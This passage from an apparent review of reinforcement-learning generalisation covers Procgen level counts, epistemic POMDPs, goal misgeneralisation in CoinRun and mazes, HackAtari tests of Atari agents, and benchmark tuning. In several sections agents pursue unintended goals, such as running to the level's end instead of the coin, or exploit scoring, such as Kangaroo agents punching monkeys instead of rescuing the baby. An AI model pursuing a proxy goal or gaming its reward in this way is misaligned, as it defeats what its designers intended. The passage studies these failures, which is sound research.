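The reward, the network and the algorithm were the same in every row, so the number of levels explains the difference. This is some of the clearest evidence in this debate. An agent trained on 100 levels completes almost all of them but fails on a third of new ones. With the same reward and an unlimited supply of levels, there is no gap between performance in training and on new levels.

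Two other games in the study showed the same pattern. In a maze game, agents had to train on about 64,000 mazes before the gap between training mazes and new ones almost disappeared. In a harder version of CoinRun, with coins scattered around the level and a reward for each one, agents that trained on 100 levels scored 14.0 on those levels and 2.2 on new ones. With 6,400 training levels, they scored 11.7 and 11.4.

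The design of the learner also affects generalisation. After training on 500 CoinRun levels, an older, smaller network reached the coin in 70.5% of new levels, about ten percentage points less than the network in the table. Standard methods for reducing overfitting in image classifiers also helped, and adding randomness to the agent's actions during training helped more. A shortage of levels is therefore only part of the explanation, but none of these improvements came from changing the reward.

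### Sixteen games with different rewards

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) extended the experiment to 16 games in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced Procgen. They trained agents on 100 to 100,000 levels of each game. In almost every game, agents strongly overfitted to small training sets and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance.

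The games' rewards differ widely. In Maze, a mouse gets a reward only for finding the cheese. In Chaser, which resembles Ms. Pac-Man, the player gets a small reward for each orb it collects. FruitBot penalises the player for picking up anything other than fruit. Since overfitting appeared in nearly all of the games, it can't be specific to sparse or dense rewards.

The researchers also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, where an agent reached the next level only by completing the one before, roughly as agents train on Atari games. In most games, the agents became competent at the first several levels. Their performance collapsed when the levels came in a random order, and the researchers concluded that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

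Scores on new levels can overstate how well an agent generalises, because some games are easy to win by luck. Cobbe and colleagues measured the trivially achievable score by training agents that could not see the screen. On Procgen's version of CoinRun, such an agent earned half of the maximum score. The 66.6% in the table comes from a slightly different version of the game, but it is probably not much better than an agent would score there without seeing the screen.

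These experiments show that more levels can close the gap while the reward stays the same. The reward may still matter, since a different one might have produced a smaller gap with the same 100 levels. In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents trained with PPO on a single version of a simulated machine did badly when its physical parameters changed. When an evolutionary search adjusted extra reward terms, returns in the unseen versions rose on all four tasks. A good reward can therefore make up for some lack of variety in the training environments, at least when the physics changes and the task looks much the same.

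### Why a perfect training score is not enough

The best possible policy for the training levels may be the wrong strategy for new ones. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) explains why, using the example of an imagined robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in whichever zoo it is sent to. It can look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. With enough practice, it can learn to read the map of every training zoo perfectly, so reading maps earns the higher return in training. But if it misreads more than 5% of new maps, looking through the windows would work better in new zoos.

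Ghosh and colleagues turned this into an experiment using a standard set of small clothing pictures. In each episode, an agent sees one picture and guesses its label until the guess is correct. Each wrong guess earns a reward of −1. They trained an agent with DQN, a widely used algorithm that estimates the value of each action. The agent learned to give one fixed answer to each picture, which is the best policy for pictures whose labels it knows. When it saw a new picture and guessed wrong, it repeated that guess at every step.

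To see what this costs, suppose the agent's experience suggests that a new picture is a shirt with probability 0.6, a coat with probability 0.3 and a dress with probability 0.1. If it works by elimination, it guesses "shirt", then "coat", then "dress". On average it makes

0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5

wrong guesses. An agent without memory can't eliminate anything, because the picture looks the same after a wrong guess as before. It can still vary its answers at random. If it chooses label i with probability π_i each time, and label i is correct, it needs 1/π_i guesses on average. With p_i as the probability that label i is correct, the average number of wrong guesses is therefore

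p₁/π₁ + p₂/π₂ + p₃/π₃ − 1

This is smallest when each π_i is proportional to the square root of p_i.

| Strategy on the new picture | Average wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Always guess "shirt" | None on 60% of such pictures, but never correct on the other 40% |
| Guess each label as often as it is likely to be correct | 2.0 |
| Guess in proportion to the square roots | 1.7 |
| Work by elimination | 0.5 |

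All of these strategies work equally well on the training pictures. The agent can identify each label with certainty, so its first guess is always right and it never needs a second. The reward correctly describes the task, but training gives the agent no incentive to learn what to do after a mistake. Ghosh and colleagues confirmed this with two modified versions of the DQN agent, one that guessed at random after its first mistake and one that worked by elimination. Both matched the original in training and beat it on new pictures.

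The general argument treats a new level as a problem with hidden information. Let D be everything the agent experienced in training, and let M be one way the whole environment might work that is consistent with D. In the example, each M is a different rule for labelling pictures. The expected return of a policy π in testing is then

E[ J_M(π) | D ]

where J_M(π) is the policy's return if M is true, and the average runs over every M in proportion to its probability given D. (This assumes that the agent started with reasonable prior beliefs.) The agent can't see which M it is in, so the task is partly observed even when the screen shows everything. Ghosh and colleagues call this an epistemic POMDP, where POMDP stands for partially observable Markov decision process.

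The policy that maximises this average may need memory, so that it can learn from its mistakes during an episode. It may even choose actions that are not the best in any single M, as the zookeeper does when it looks through windows although every zoo has an accurate map. More training levels help because they rule out more possibilities. An agent trained on enough pictures is nearly always certain, so its choice of strategy hardly matters. When there are few pictures, even an ideal learner will make some mistakes, and one that only maximises its training return can do far worse.

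### Getting more from 200 levels

The same paper tested a remedy on four Procgen games, using the standard 200 training levels. The method trains four policies on overlapping samples of the levels and penalises each for differing from a combined policy. The combined policy gives weight to an action if any of the four makes it likely, so it spreads probability over several actions on levels where the four differ. It beat PPO on new levels in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and matched it in BigFish. In all four games, it had a smaller gap than PPO between performance on training levels and on new ones.

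When Ghosh and colleagues reduced the number of training mazes to 50, PPO's return on new mazes fell during training and ended below that of the random policy it started from, even though the reward was correct throughout. The new method avoided this decline.

Two recent methods change the learner and leave the game's reward as it was. For *Leveraging weights signals*, Moulin, Elbers and two colleagues (2025) trained 3,000 CoinRun agents on just 20 levels each, tested each agent on 500 new levels, and taught a second network to predict the results from the agent's weights. When they added this prediction to PPO's training objective, the new agents generalised better than ordinary PPO agents. In *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported that making value estimates more stable gave competitive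 results on Procgen.

### 100,000 levels with the coin in the same place

A large number of levels doesn't help if they all share the feature that later changes. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* trained CoinRun agents on 100,000 levels, far more than the 4,000 that nearly closed the gap in the earlier experiment. The platforms and monsters varied, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the coin was elsewhere, the agents still ran to the end of the level.

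The agents could still jump over obstacles and avoid monsters in the new levels. The researchers therefore distinguish goal misgeneralisation from a failure of capability, where an agent gets stuck or acts at random. A capable agent with the wrong goal can do more damage than an incapable one. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes an agent that trained alongside an expert bot, which always visited a set of coloured spheres in the right order. When a bot that used the wrong order replaced the expert, the agent followed it. Although the agent could observe its own reward, it kept collecting penalties and scored lower than it would have by standing still.

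The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the CoinRun result as its example of goal misgeneralisation and says the agent ignored the coin, though the agent often picked it up by accident. A replication, *CoinRun* (2023), found that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, while a program that chose at random between running right and jumping right got it in 55.5%. The agent's small advantage may simply reflect its skill at staying alive.

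The original researchers also tested what the agent was heading for by letting it pass through the wall at the end of the level. In all 114 episodes where it reached the wall, it kept moving right. Yet the part of the network that estimates value gave its highest estimate just before the wall. The same reward had taught two parts of the agent to favour different things, neither of which was the coin.

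### How many levels have to be different

Moving the coin in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and moving it in more levels helped further. The researchers found a similar effect in a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they let the cheese appear in a larger region around the corner, agents became better at finding it anywhere in the maze, but they kept relying on its usual location until the region was quite large.

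In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three maze games and varied the share of levels where the intended goal and an easier substitute lead to different behaviour. In two of the games, agents learned the wrong goal unless about 10% of the levels were of this kind. In the third, about 1% was enough.

A few informative levels may not help, because the reward penalises the mistake too rarely to change the average return much. Suppose the best possible return is 1 on every level, and the cheese is away from the corner in a share α of them. A mouse that always runs to the corner then averages at least 1 − α. With α = 0.01, that is at least 0.99, so training that stops anywhere within 0.01 of the best possible return may produce this mouse.

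One remedy is to choose training levels by regret, which is how far the policy's return falls short of the best possible return. The mouse that runs to the corner has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere and none when the cheese is there, so training that favours high-regret levels will show it more of the levels where it goes wrong. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy that nearly minimises its worst-case regret can't misgeneralise in this way on any of the available levels.

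In practice, the regret-based methods usually needed fewer informative levels than random sampling. The best of them learned the right goal in all three games at every share of informative levels tested, down to one in 100,000. But this method calculated the best possible return exactly by solving each maze with a separate program, which designers of harder tasks usually can't do. When the researchers estimated that return from the agent's past results, one regret-based method did worse than random sampling in the most complicated game.

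These methods change which levels the agent practises on but keep its reward the same, so they support the environment explanation. But they work only if the reward is correct on the rare levels, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out. If a designer forgot to account for lava in the reward, as in Lavaland, showing the agent more lava would only reinforce the mistake.

### Was the coin reward really correct?

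A critic could object that the CoinRun reward was incomplete. An agent receives only the numbers that a reward formula produces, not the formula itself. On the training levels, a formula that gives 10 for touching the coin produces the same number at every step as one that gives 10 for reaching the end of the level. The designers would have trained the same agent with either formula, so it seems arbitrary to say that they rewarded it for finding coins.

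*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* accepts much of this. It states that its CoinRun and maze environments underspecify the reward, and that misgeneralisation is then unavoidable unless the learner happens to favour the intended goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may lead to goal misgeneralisation.

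The objection is correct that reward and environment can't be fully separated, because what an agent learns from a reward depends on the situations in which it receives it. But this gives little support to critics of reward design. If the coin is always at the end of the level, a bonus for approaching the coin is also a bonus for approaching the end. Any reward that depends only on the coin will have the same ambiguity, however carefully it is designed. The designer has to add levels where the coin is elsewhere, or change the learner so that it favours coins over places.

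Agents can also learn the wrong goal even when training contains the information they need. In another experiment from *Goal Misgeneralization*, an agent received a reward of +1 for each apple it collected and −1 whenever a monster hit it. It could also pick up shields, which gave no reward but protected it from monsters. During 25-step training episodes, monsters were nearly always present, so shields were nearly always useful. In 200-step tests, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained with the same reward on 100-step episodes encountered situations without monsters and learned to stop collecting shields once the monsters were gone.

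When several goals fit the training levels, the learner's own biases help to decide which one it pursues. In one test, agents that had learned to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Brown and Young (2026) studied such choices more systematically in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to find objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes, then had them choose between pairs of objects, including new ones. These agents tended to follow shape more than colour, whereas the agents in the earlier test favoured colour, so there may be no simple rule for which feature an agent will follow.

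Brown and Young trained some agents on one object and then on another. After the second stage, these agents still valued the features they had learned to value in the first, even when the second object had none of them. When the two objects shared a feature, reversing the training order could considerably change the agent's final preferences. Two agents that earn the same rewards for the same objects can therefore end up with different goals.

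### Varying the goals as well

The largest experiments with environment diversity also vary the task. In *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026) write that generated environments have made more general agents possible. Their examples include two DeepMind projects. One of them, XLand (2021), generates three-dimensional worlds together with games to play in them, such as finding an object or keeping it away from another player. The agent receives its current goal as an input and earns a reward while the goal is met. After training on a huge number of these games, the agent could make progress on many it had never played, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag.

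AdA followed in 2023. It trained on a still larger range of XLand tasks and had a memory that lasted across several attempts at the same task. When one approach to an unfamiliar task failed, it could try another on the next attempt without any change to its weights. Ghosh and colleagues' analysis supports this kind of strategy, but an agent has no incentive to learn it unless it meets unfamiliar tasks in training.

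These agents are strong evidence that broad training produces broad competence, but they don't show whether varied rewards or varied environments were responsible. Every new goal in XLand is also a new reward function, so its results fit both the view that single-task rewards make agents narrow and the view that narrow environments do. Separating the two explanations would require training one group of agents on a single goal in many worlds and another on many goals in a single world. SIMA 2's success in new games is similarly ambiguous because its training varied both the games and the instructions.

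Recent work with world models comes closer to varying the environment alone. Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Imagined Autocurricula*, started from recordings of Procgen games by players of mixed ability. They trained one network to generate what would happen next on the screen, and another to predict the game's reward. The agent then trained entirely inside these generated games:

1. It starts from a moment in the recordings and plays on for a random number of steps, while the world model generates each new screen.
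2. The method gives that starting point a score, which is high if events turned out better than the agent's value estimates had predicted.
3. Half of the time, the agent returns to starting points with high scores or to ones it hasn't practised recently. Otherwise it tries a new one.

On unseen levels of seven Procgen games, these agents did considerably better than the best existing methods for learning from recordings. The goal stayed the same throughout each game, so a wider range of goals can't explain the improvement. It probably came from the generated experience, though the existing methods also differed in other ways.

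## Atari agents tested on simpler versions of their games

Procgen trains an agent on hundreds of levels, whereas the older and more widely used Atari benchmark trains and tests it on the same game. When researchers alter the game before the test, the agent's score usually drops sharply, even if the change makes the game easier for people. The reward in these games is the score, which professional game developers designed for human players decades ago, so these results may be weaker evidence for the critics of reward design than they appear.

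### What an Atari score measures

The Arcade Learning Environment, introduced in 2013, runs dozens of games for the Atari 2600 console. An agent sees the screen, chooses joystick actions and receives changes in the score as its reward. Researchers normally use the same algorithm for every game but train a separate agent on each.

Points mean different things in different games, so researchers convert them into a human-normalised score:

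(A − R) / |H − R|

Here A is the agent's score, H is a human expert's score and R is the score of an agent that acts at random. In Pong, a random agent scores −20.7 and the expert 14.6, so a PPO agent that scores 18 has a normalised score of 38.7 / 35.3, or about 110%. The same calculation gives PPO 824% in Boxing and only 6% in Frostbite, based on results from the largest study described below.

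A high average over many games is good evidence that an algorithm is general, but very little evidence that any one agent is, since the agent that scores 824% in Boxing has never played Pong. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) trained a single network on 26 games and used separately trained single-game agents as the upper bound for comparison. Like Gato, though, the network was tested only on games it had practised. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that task success measures behaviour only under the conditions of the test.

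Researchers sometimes adjust the score to help the agent learn. In Pong, *Learning Rules from Rewards* (2022) added 0.1 to the reward at every time step to encourage the agent to play for longer. Such adjustments are small compared with writing a reward from scratch, so poor generalisation in these games is hard to attribute to a reward tailored to the agent.

### Harder modes and altered boards

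Many Atari cartridges came with alternative modes that made changes such as altering the speed of traffic or hiding some objects. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) used these modes to test generalisation. They trained DQN agents for 50 million frames on the default versions of four games, then ran the agents on other versions without further training. For comparison, they trained new agents on each of those other versions, also for 50 million frames.

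| Game and change | Trained on the default version | Trained on the changed version |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway, some cars speed up and slow down | 15.8 | 29.9 |
| Freeway, faster and heavier traffic | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Breakout, hidden bricks | 43.4 | 67.6 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields | 258.9 | 753.6 |
| Hero, starts at level 5 | 82.1 | 1,425.2 |

In Freeway, a chicken crosses a road and earns a point each time it reaches the other side. The same strategy, going up while avoiding cars, works in every mode. Yet in the mode with heavier traffic, the agent trained on the default version scored 0.2, while always taking the single best action scored 5.0. The agent's score in this mode rose early in training and later fell while its score on the default version was still improving, which is the usual pattern of overfitting.

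Farebrother and colleagues then added two standard methods for reducing overfitting, dropout and a penalty on large weights, without changing the games' rewards. The score rose from 15.8 to 20.6 in the first Freeway mode and from 259 to 456 in Space Invaders with moving shields, but fell from 43 to 31 in Breakout. Some of the failure was therefore due to the learner's design, but these methods didn't eliminate the failure.

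Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made much smaller changes. They rebuilt the game Amidar so that they could alter the board before play. In Amidar, the player fills in the lines of a grid by walking along them and earns points for each new segment. In one example, they filled in one segment in advance, and the agent's total reward fell about tenfold even though it started closer to finishing the level.

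The agents did worst when some segments were already filled or when the player started somewhere new. They often stood still until an enemy caught them. Agents trained in these situations reached 77% and 90% of the normal score, so the situations were not especially difficult.

Witty and colleagues also trained an agent that took 50 random actions at the start of each episode, so it began from more varied positions. The reward was the same, but the agent's scores on the altered boards nearly doubled. This supports the environment explanation and fits the results from CoinRun and Procgen.

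### Editing the game's memory

Many of the alternative modes are harder than the default game, so a lower score might only reflect the added difficulty. HackAtari avoids this problem by including many changes that make a game easier. The games' source code isn't public, so HackAtari changes the numbers in the console's memory while the game runs, which lets it stop cars, remove enemies or recolour objects. *HackAtari* (2024) introduced an early version, and the suite has since grown to more than 224 variations of 33 games.

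The main study is *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, by Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025). Its main comparison covers six kinds of agent that learn from pixels, including DQN, PPO and IMPALA, on 32 variations of 17 games. Each agent had trained on the original game for 200 million frames, which is about 39 days of continuous play at the console's normal speed, and was tested on the variations with no further training.

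They also recruited people online to play 15 of the games, with one variation each. Participants practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes while the researchers recorded their scores, and then played the variation for 15 minutes. The paper's main text gives both 128 and 134 participants. According to its appendix, 160 people completed the study, and exclusions for reasons such as technical problems or giving up on the game left 128, or only eight or nine per game.

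The table shows some of the scores, with the original game before the arrow and the variation after it.

| Game | Change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | All cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Frostbite | Ice floes lined up and still | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Kangaroo | No monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
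| Boxing | Player's boxer is red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Breakout | Paddle and ball are red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Space Invaders | Shields moved by 3 pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

People improved on 13 of the 15 variations. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars, and clearly worse in the new Ms. Pac-Man maze, so those two variations may not be simplifications. Most of the agents' scores fell sharply. IMPALA was the most robust of the pixel-based agents, but it lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 variations.

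Even so, IMPALA's average over the full set of variations stayed above the human reference. But that reference is a professional games tester's score on the original game, and some variations change how many points are available. In Asterix, for example, IMPALA's score rose from 3,543 to 240,218 when the player's character became Obelix. A random agent's score also rose, by a factor of about nine, so the variation evidently awards more points for the same play. In a more informative direct comparison with the participants, IMPALA outscored them on 12 of the 15 original games but on only five of the variations.

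Blüml and colleagues also tested object-centred agents, which receive information about the objects on the screen instead of the full image. Their performance generally fell less. Colour changes hardly affected them, and one agent that received only the outlines of objects scored 96 in Boxing with either colour of boxer. The most robust type, called SCoBots, lost about 20% of its performance overall. Many rule changes still caused large drops, and three of the object-centred agents scored zero in Freeway when the cars stopped.

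### How the Pong shortcut works

Pong is the clearest case, because several experiments reveal which cue the agents were using. Each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, and wins a point when the other player misses. The reward is +1 for a point won and −1 for a point lost. Agents learn the wrong strategy as follows:

1. The game's program moves the opponent's paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it.
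2. The height of that paddle therefore closely follows the height of the ball. *Learning Rules from Rewards* measured a correlation of 0.84 in ten random games, and a later study found one above 0.99.
3. The agent needs to know the ball's height, and it can get almost the same information from the opponent's paddle. The paddle may even be the more reliable guide, because the ball flickers on the screen.
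4. The agent learns to line up its own paddle with the opponent's. It returns the ball and earns as much reward as if it had watched the ball.
5. HackAtari freezes the opponent's paddle after each return, until the agent hits the ball back. The paddle no longer shows where the ball is going, so the agent puts its own paddle in the wrong place and misses.

In the frozen-paddle version, DQN's average score fell from 19 to −15 and PPO's from 18 to −15, where −21 means losing every point. IMPALA's fell only from 9 to 6, so IMPALA probably relied on the paddle much less. The average human score rose from −15.2 to −12.2.

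The study's main measure is the percentage change in how far a player scores above a random agent, which scores −20.6 in both versions of Pong. DQN scored 39.6 points above random in the original and 5.6 above it in the variation, a fall of 86%. IMPALA lost three points and people gained three, but these changes amount to a 10% loss for IMPALA and a 55% gain for people, because people started much closer to random. People look better at Pong on this measure than they were, since IMPALA still beat them by 18 points in the variation.

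In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) traced the shortcut with SCoBots, agents they built to choose actions using a decision tree that people can read. In Pong, the tree compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. A common method for inspecting ordinary networks, which highlights the parts of the screen that affect a decision, had not revealed the shortcut because it marked the ball and both paddles as important.

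When the researchers hid the opponent's paddle, both the SCoBots and the ordinary networks fell to the level of random play. The researchers then removed the opponent from the SCoBots' inputs and trained them again without changing the reward. The new agents had to use the ball, and they could play both the normal game and the version with the hidden opponent.

Neuwirth and Riley (2021) suspected the shortcut three years before Delfosse and colleagues described it as previously unknown. For *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, they wrote their own version of Pong with the usual reward and trained agents against an opponent that always followed the ball. Against that opponent, the agents often won every point they needed. They did no better than random against a person, or against an opponent that moved randomly while the ball was travelling away from it.

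Neuwirth and Riley then increased the ball's diameter from 2 pixels to 6 to make it easier to see. The resulting agent could compete with a person, though they don't report scores for those matches. In *Does DQN really learn?* (2022), training against an opponent whose behaviour changed also produced more robust Pong agents. Making the ball clearer or the opponent less predictable can therefore help without changing the aim of the game.

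### Does a lower score prove a shortcut?

An agent may fail on a simpler version of a game because the situation is unfamiliar. Stopped cars make Freeway trivial for a person, but they are new to an agent that has only ever seen moving cars. Its network may give arbitrary outputs there even if it never relied on any particular misleading cue. Likewise, agents that fail when a boxer turns red may no longer recognise the boxer. Such failures therefore don't establish Blüml and colleagues' claim that if people cope with a change and an agent doesn't, the agent must have been choosing its actions for the wrong reasons.

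This objection is weaker for Pong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, a 2025 paper that uses the same frozen-paddle test, notes that the variation doesn't visibly change the game's graphics. Only the relative positions of the ball and paddles are unusual, so an agent that followed the ball should still cope. Together with the decision tree and the retrained SCoBots, this is strong evidence of a real shortcut. For most of the other games, the only evidence is a lower score.

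The comparison with people has problems too. The human players already knew what cars, ladders and balls are, while the agents started with random weights. The players always played the variation last, and no control group played the original game twice, so some of their improvement may have come from practice. They could also learn during their 15 minutes on the variation, whereas the agents' weights were fixed. The study's example instruction page for Freeway told players that all the cars would be stopped.

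Practice time can't explain the whole difference. Farebrother and colleagues let their Freeway agent continue training on the version where cars change speed. After another 10 million frames, or about 46 hours of play, its score had risen only from 15.8 to 20.8, still below the roughly 31 it had scored on the default version.

Agents that start near the maximum score can't improve much, so comparing their gains with people's is unfair. But this doesn't explain a fall from 99 to −1. The study is good evidence that agents with excellent Atari scores often can't handle small changes, but weaker evidence about how their reasoning compares with a person's.

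### When the score rewards the wrong thing

Blüml and colleagues conclude that reward alone is not enough to build agents that truly understand their tasks. But their experiment can't show whether a different reward would have helped, because they trained every agent only on the original game, with the usual score as its reward.

Knox and colleagues checked whether driving rewards favoured bad behaviour, and the same check can be applied to Pong. In the frozen-paddle version, an agent that returns the ball scores higher than one that misses, so the fault is in the policy rather than the reward. This is another case of goal misgeneralisation, like CoinRun.

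In Kangaroo, however, PPO's fall from 13,525 to zero when HackAtari removes the monkeys probably does come partly from the reward. The player is a mother kangaroo who is meant to climb to the top floor and rescue her baby, but Delfosse and colleagues found that punching monkeys earns more points in total. Agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch. Without the monkeys, those points disappear, and the agents have never learned to climb. Seaquest may be similar. With its enemies removed, the player's submarine can no longer score by shooting them and has to rescue divers. PPO and IMPALA scored zero, while people averaged about 12,000.

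These cases support the claim that a reward can teach behaviour that fails elsewhere, but they don't support the claim that tailoring a reward to the agent causes the problem. The fix in Kangaroo was *more* reward design. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward based on the distance to the baby, and their agents then completed the level. (They had also removed some of the agents' inputs, so the added reward may not deserve all the credit.)

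Skiing penalises the player for time at every step but rewards passing between the flags only at the end. This scoring is sensible for people, who already know what the flags are for, but the ordinary agents did worse than random play. The guided SCoBots, which received extra rewards for speed and for moving towards the flags, reached human scores.

### Newer tests and an experiment still to run

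The same research group has since rebuilt more than 45 of the games from scratch. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) trained PPO agents on 15 unmodified games and tested them on a wider set of changes. Performance again mostly fell and rarely improved. This makes it less likely that the earlier failures were a side effect of editing the console's memory, although it isn't an independent replication.

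Vision-language models, which take images and written instructions, can now also play Atari games. *AtariBench* (2026) reports that, in some games, telling the model to survive can change both its behaviour and its score. A test that changes only the game would therefore miss any sensitivity to small changes in the instructions.

Neither the 2025 study nor the JAXtari test described here changed the reward during training. The new software makes this much easier because it can change a game's scoring as well as its rules, and it can train a PPO agent from pixels for 100 million steps in under an hour on one graphics processor. Researchers could train one group of Kangaroo agents on the original score and another with a penalty for punching, then test both without monkeys. They could also train agents on half of the variations with the original score and test them on the rest. Comparing the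 results of the two experiments would show how much of the failure in Kangaroo comes from its score and how much from practising a single version of the game.

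## Benchmark tuning and what simplified environments can predict

An Atari agent's score depends on many choices besides the reward, such as how many frames the agent sees at once, which joystick movements it may use, whether losing a life ends the episode and how quickly the network learns. Researchers usually try several options and keep whichever scores best. Critics are partly right to suspect that the result works only on the benchmark where it was tuned. But most of the evidence comes from retraining algorithms in each new environment, so it reveals little about how an already trained agent would perform there.

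### What people tune besides the reward

Hyperparameters are settings that the designer fixes before training, such as the learning rate and the discount rate. In robotics, people often leave these at their defaults and work on the environment instead. Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024), in *Position*, call this environment shaping, which means changing the training environment so that the robot can learn in it. Reward shaping is one form. Engineers also shape:

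- observations, for instance by giving a walking robot its speed relative to its own body instead of the simulator's raw data
- actions, for instance by letting a robot hand choose target positions for its joints, which a separate controller smooths and converts into motor torques
- resets, since placing a robot on rough ground in a random pose would often put its feet inside the terrain (engineers may start it on a flat patch and let it walk off)
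- episode ends, for instance by stopping a humanoid's episode when its torso drops too low
- curricula, for instance by asking a robot to run slowly at first and then faster.

Park, Margolis and Agrawal measured how much these choices matter for three simulated robots. They removed one choice at a time, trained a new policy, and tested every policy in an environment with no shaping. Higher scores are better, but the scores aren't comparable between robots.

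| What they removed | Robot hand | Humanoid | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38,777 | 7,554 | −45 |
| Dense reward | 0 | 5,237 | −2,789 |
| Shaped actions | 21,530 | 67 | −2,499 |
| Shaped observations | 2,114 | 0 | −2,656 |
| Early episode ends | 0 | 705 | −43 |
| Varied starting states | 0 | 5,735 | −17 |

For the humanoid, replacing the dense reward with a sparse one lowered the score by about 31%, while removing the shaped actions or observations eliminated nearly all of it. The hand needed its dense reward, but it also scored zero without early termination or varied starting states. The effect of the same choice can vary greatly between robots. Stopping episodes early, for example, made no real difference to the four-legged robot, although the paper's text describes a significant benefit for all three.

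The table is good evidence that the reward is only one of several things people have to get right before a robot learns at all, but it gives no evidence of how well the successful policies would work in new conditions.

These choices also interact. Park, Margolis and Agrawal used Eureka, the system that writes rewards with a language model, to design other parts of the four-legged robot's environment. When Eureka designed only the observations or only the actions, the robot scored 0.97 and 0.98 out of 1 respectively, about the same as with the human design. When it designed both the reward and the observations, the robot scored 0.20. Automated reward design therefore removes only part of the labour that critics complain about, because it has worked in environments where people had already designed everything else.

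Most benchmarks come with this shaping built in. An algorithm that needs no tuning on a benchmark may rely on tuning that the benchmark's creators did years earlier.

### Picking the best of many noisy results

Choosing the best of many settings inflates the reported score even when the settings make no difference. Suppose a team tries 20 settings, and with every one of them a training run succeeds half of the time. The team runs each setting three times. A given setting has a 1 in 8 chance of succeeding in all three runs, so the chance that at least one of the 20 has a perfect record is

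1 − (7/8)²⁰ ≈ 0.93

The team will probably report 100% success for a method that works half the time. With ten runs per setting, the chance that any setting succeeds on every run falls to about 2%. The team could also rerun the winning setting with new random seeds and would find that it succeeds about half the time.

Some real algorithms are about this noisy. In *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024) trained DQN 250 times with the same settings on Cartpole, a simple task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart. About 30% of the runs had returns of around 250, and the rest had returns of around 20.

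They then measured how often this noise leads to wrong conclusions. In each of six small environments, they ran four algorithms 250 times with every setting, which gave them a reliable ranking. Next, they simulated 10,000 papers by drawing small random samples from these runs. For each simulated paper, they tuned every algorithm separately for each environment and ranked the results. The table shows how often the ranking was wrong.

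| Environment | 3 runs per setting | 10 runs | 30 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 47% | 31% | 22% | 1% |
| Cartpole | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cliff World | 54% | 19% | 14% | 0% |
| Lunar Lander | 16% | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| Mountain Car | 22% | 9% | 7% | 0% |
| Puddle World | 18% | 16% | 8% | 0% |

Many published comparisons use ten runs or fewer. These environments are tiny, and 100 runs would be far too expensive for most larger ones.

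### One setting for every environment

New random seeds correct for luck, but a setting can also be truly the best in one environment and bad in another. Patterson and colleagues designed their benchmark to expose this:

1. Run every setting a few times in every environment.
2. Convert each score to a common scale, using the share of all recorded runs in that environment that scored lower. A run that beats a quarter of them gets 0.25.
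3. Average these numbers over the environments and keep the single setting with the highest average.
4. Run that setting many more times in every environment and report the results.

Scores dropped substantially when each algorithm had to use one setting in every environment. In some simulated experiments, they fell by almost 0.4 on the scale from 0 to 1. DeepQ, a variant of DQN, looked reliable in all six environments when the researchers tuned it separately for each, but with a single setting it did worse than random play in Cliff World and Lunar Lander.

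All 10,000 simulated uses of the benchmark produced the correct overall ranking of the four algorithms, with only three tuning runs per setting. This result isn't directly comparable with the error rates in the table, because one ranking that pools six environments is easier to get right than six separate rankings, and the final scores came from 250 new runs.

Tuning on a few environments and testing on the rest takes less compute. When Patterson and colleagues tuned on two of the six, the rankings varied widely depending on which two they picked.

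This is strong evidence that tuning for each environment makes these algorithms look more general than they are. But DeepQ did badly in Lunar Lander because it learned badly there, so its poor performance, like reward overfitting, isn't a generalisation gap.

### Newer measurements of sensitivity

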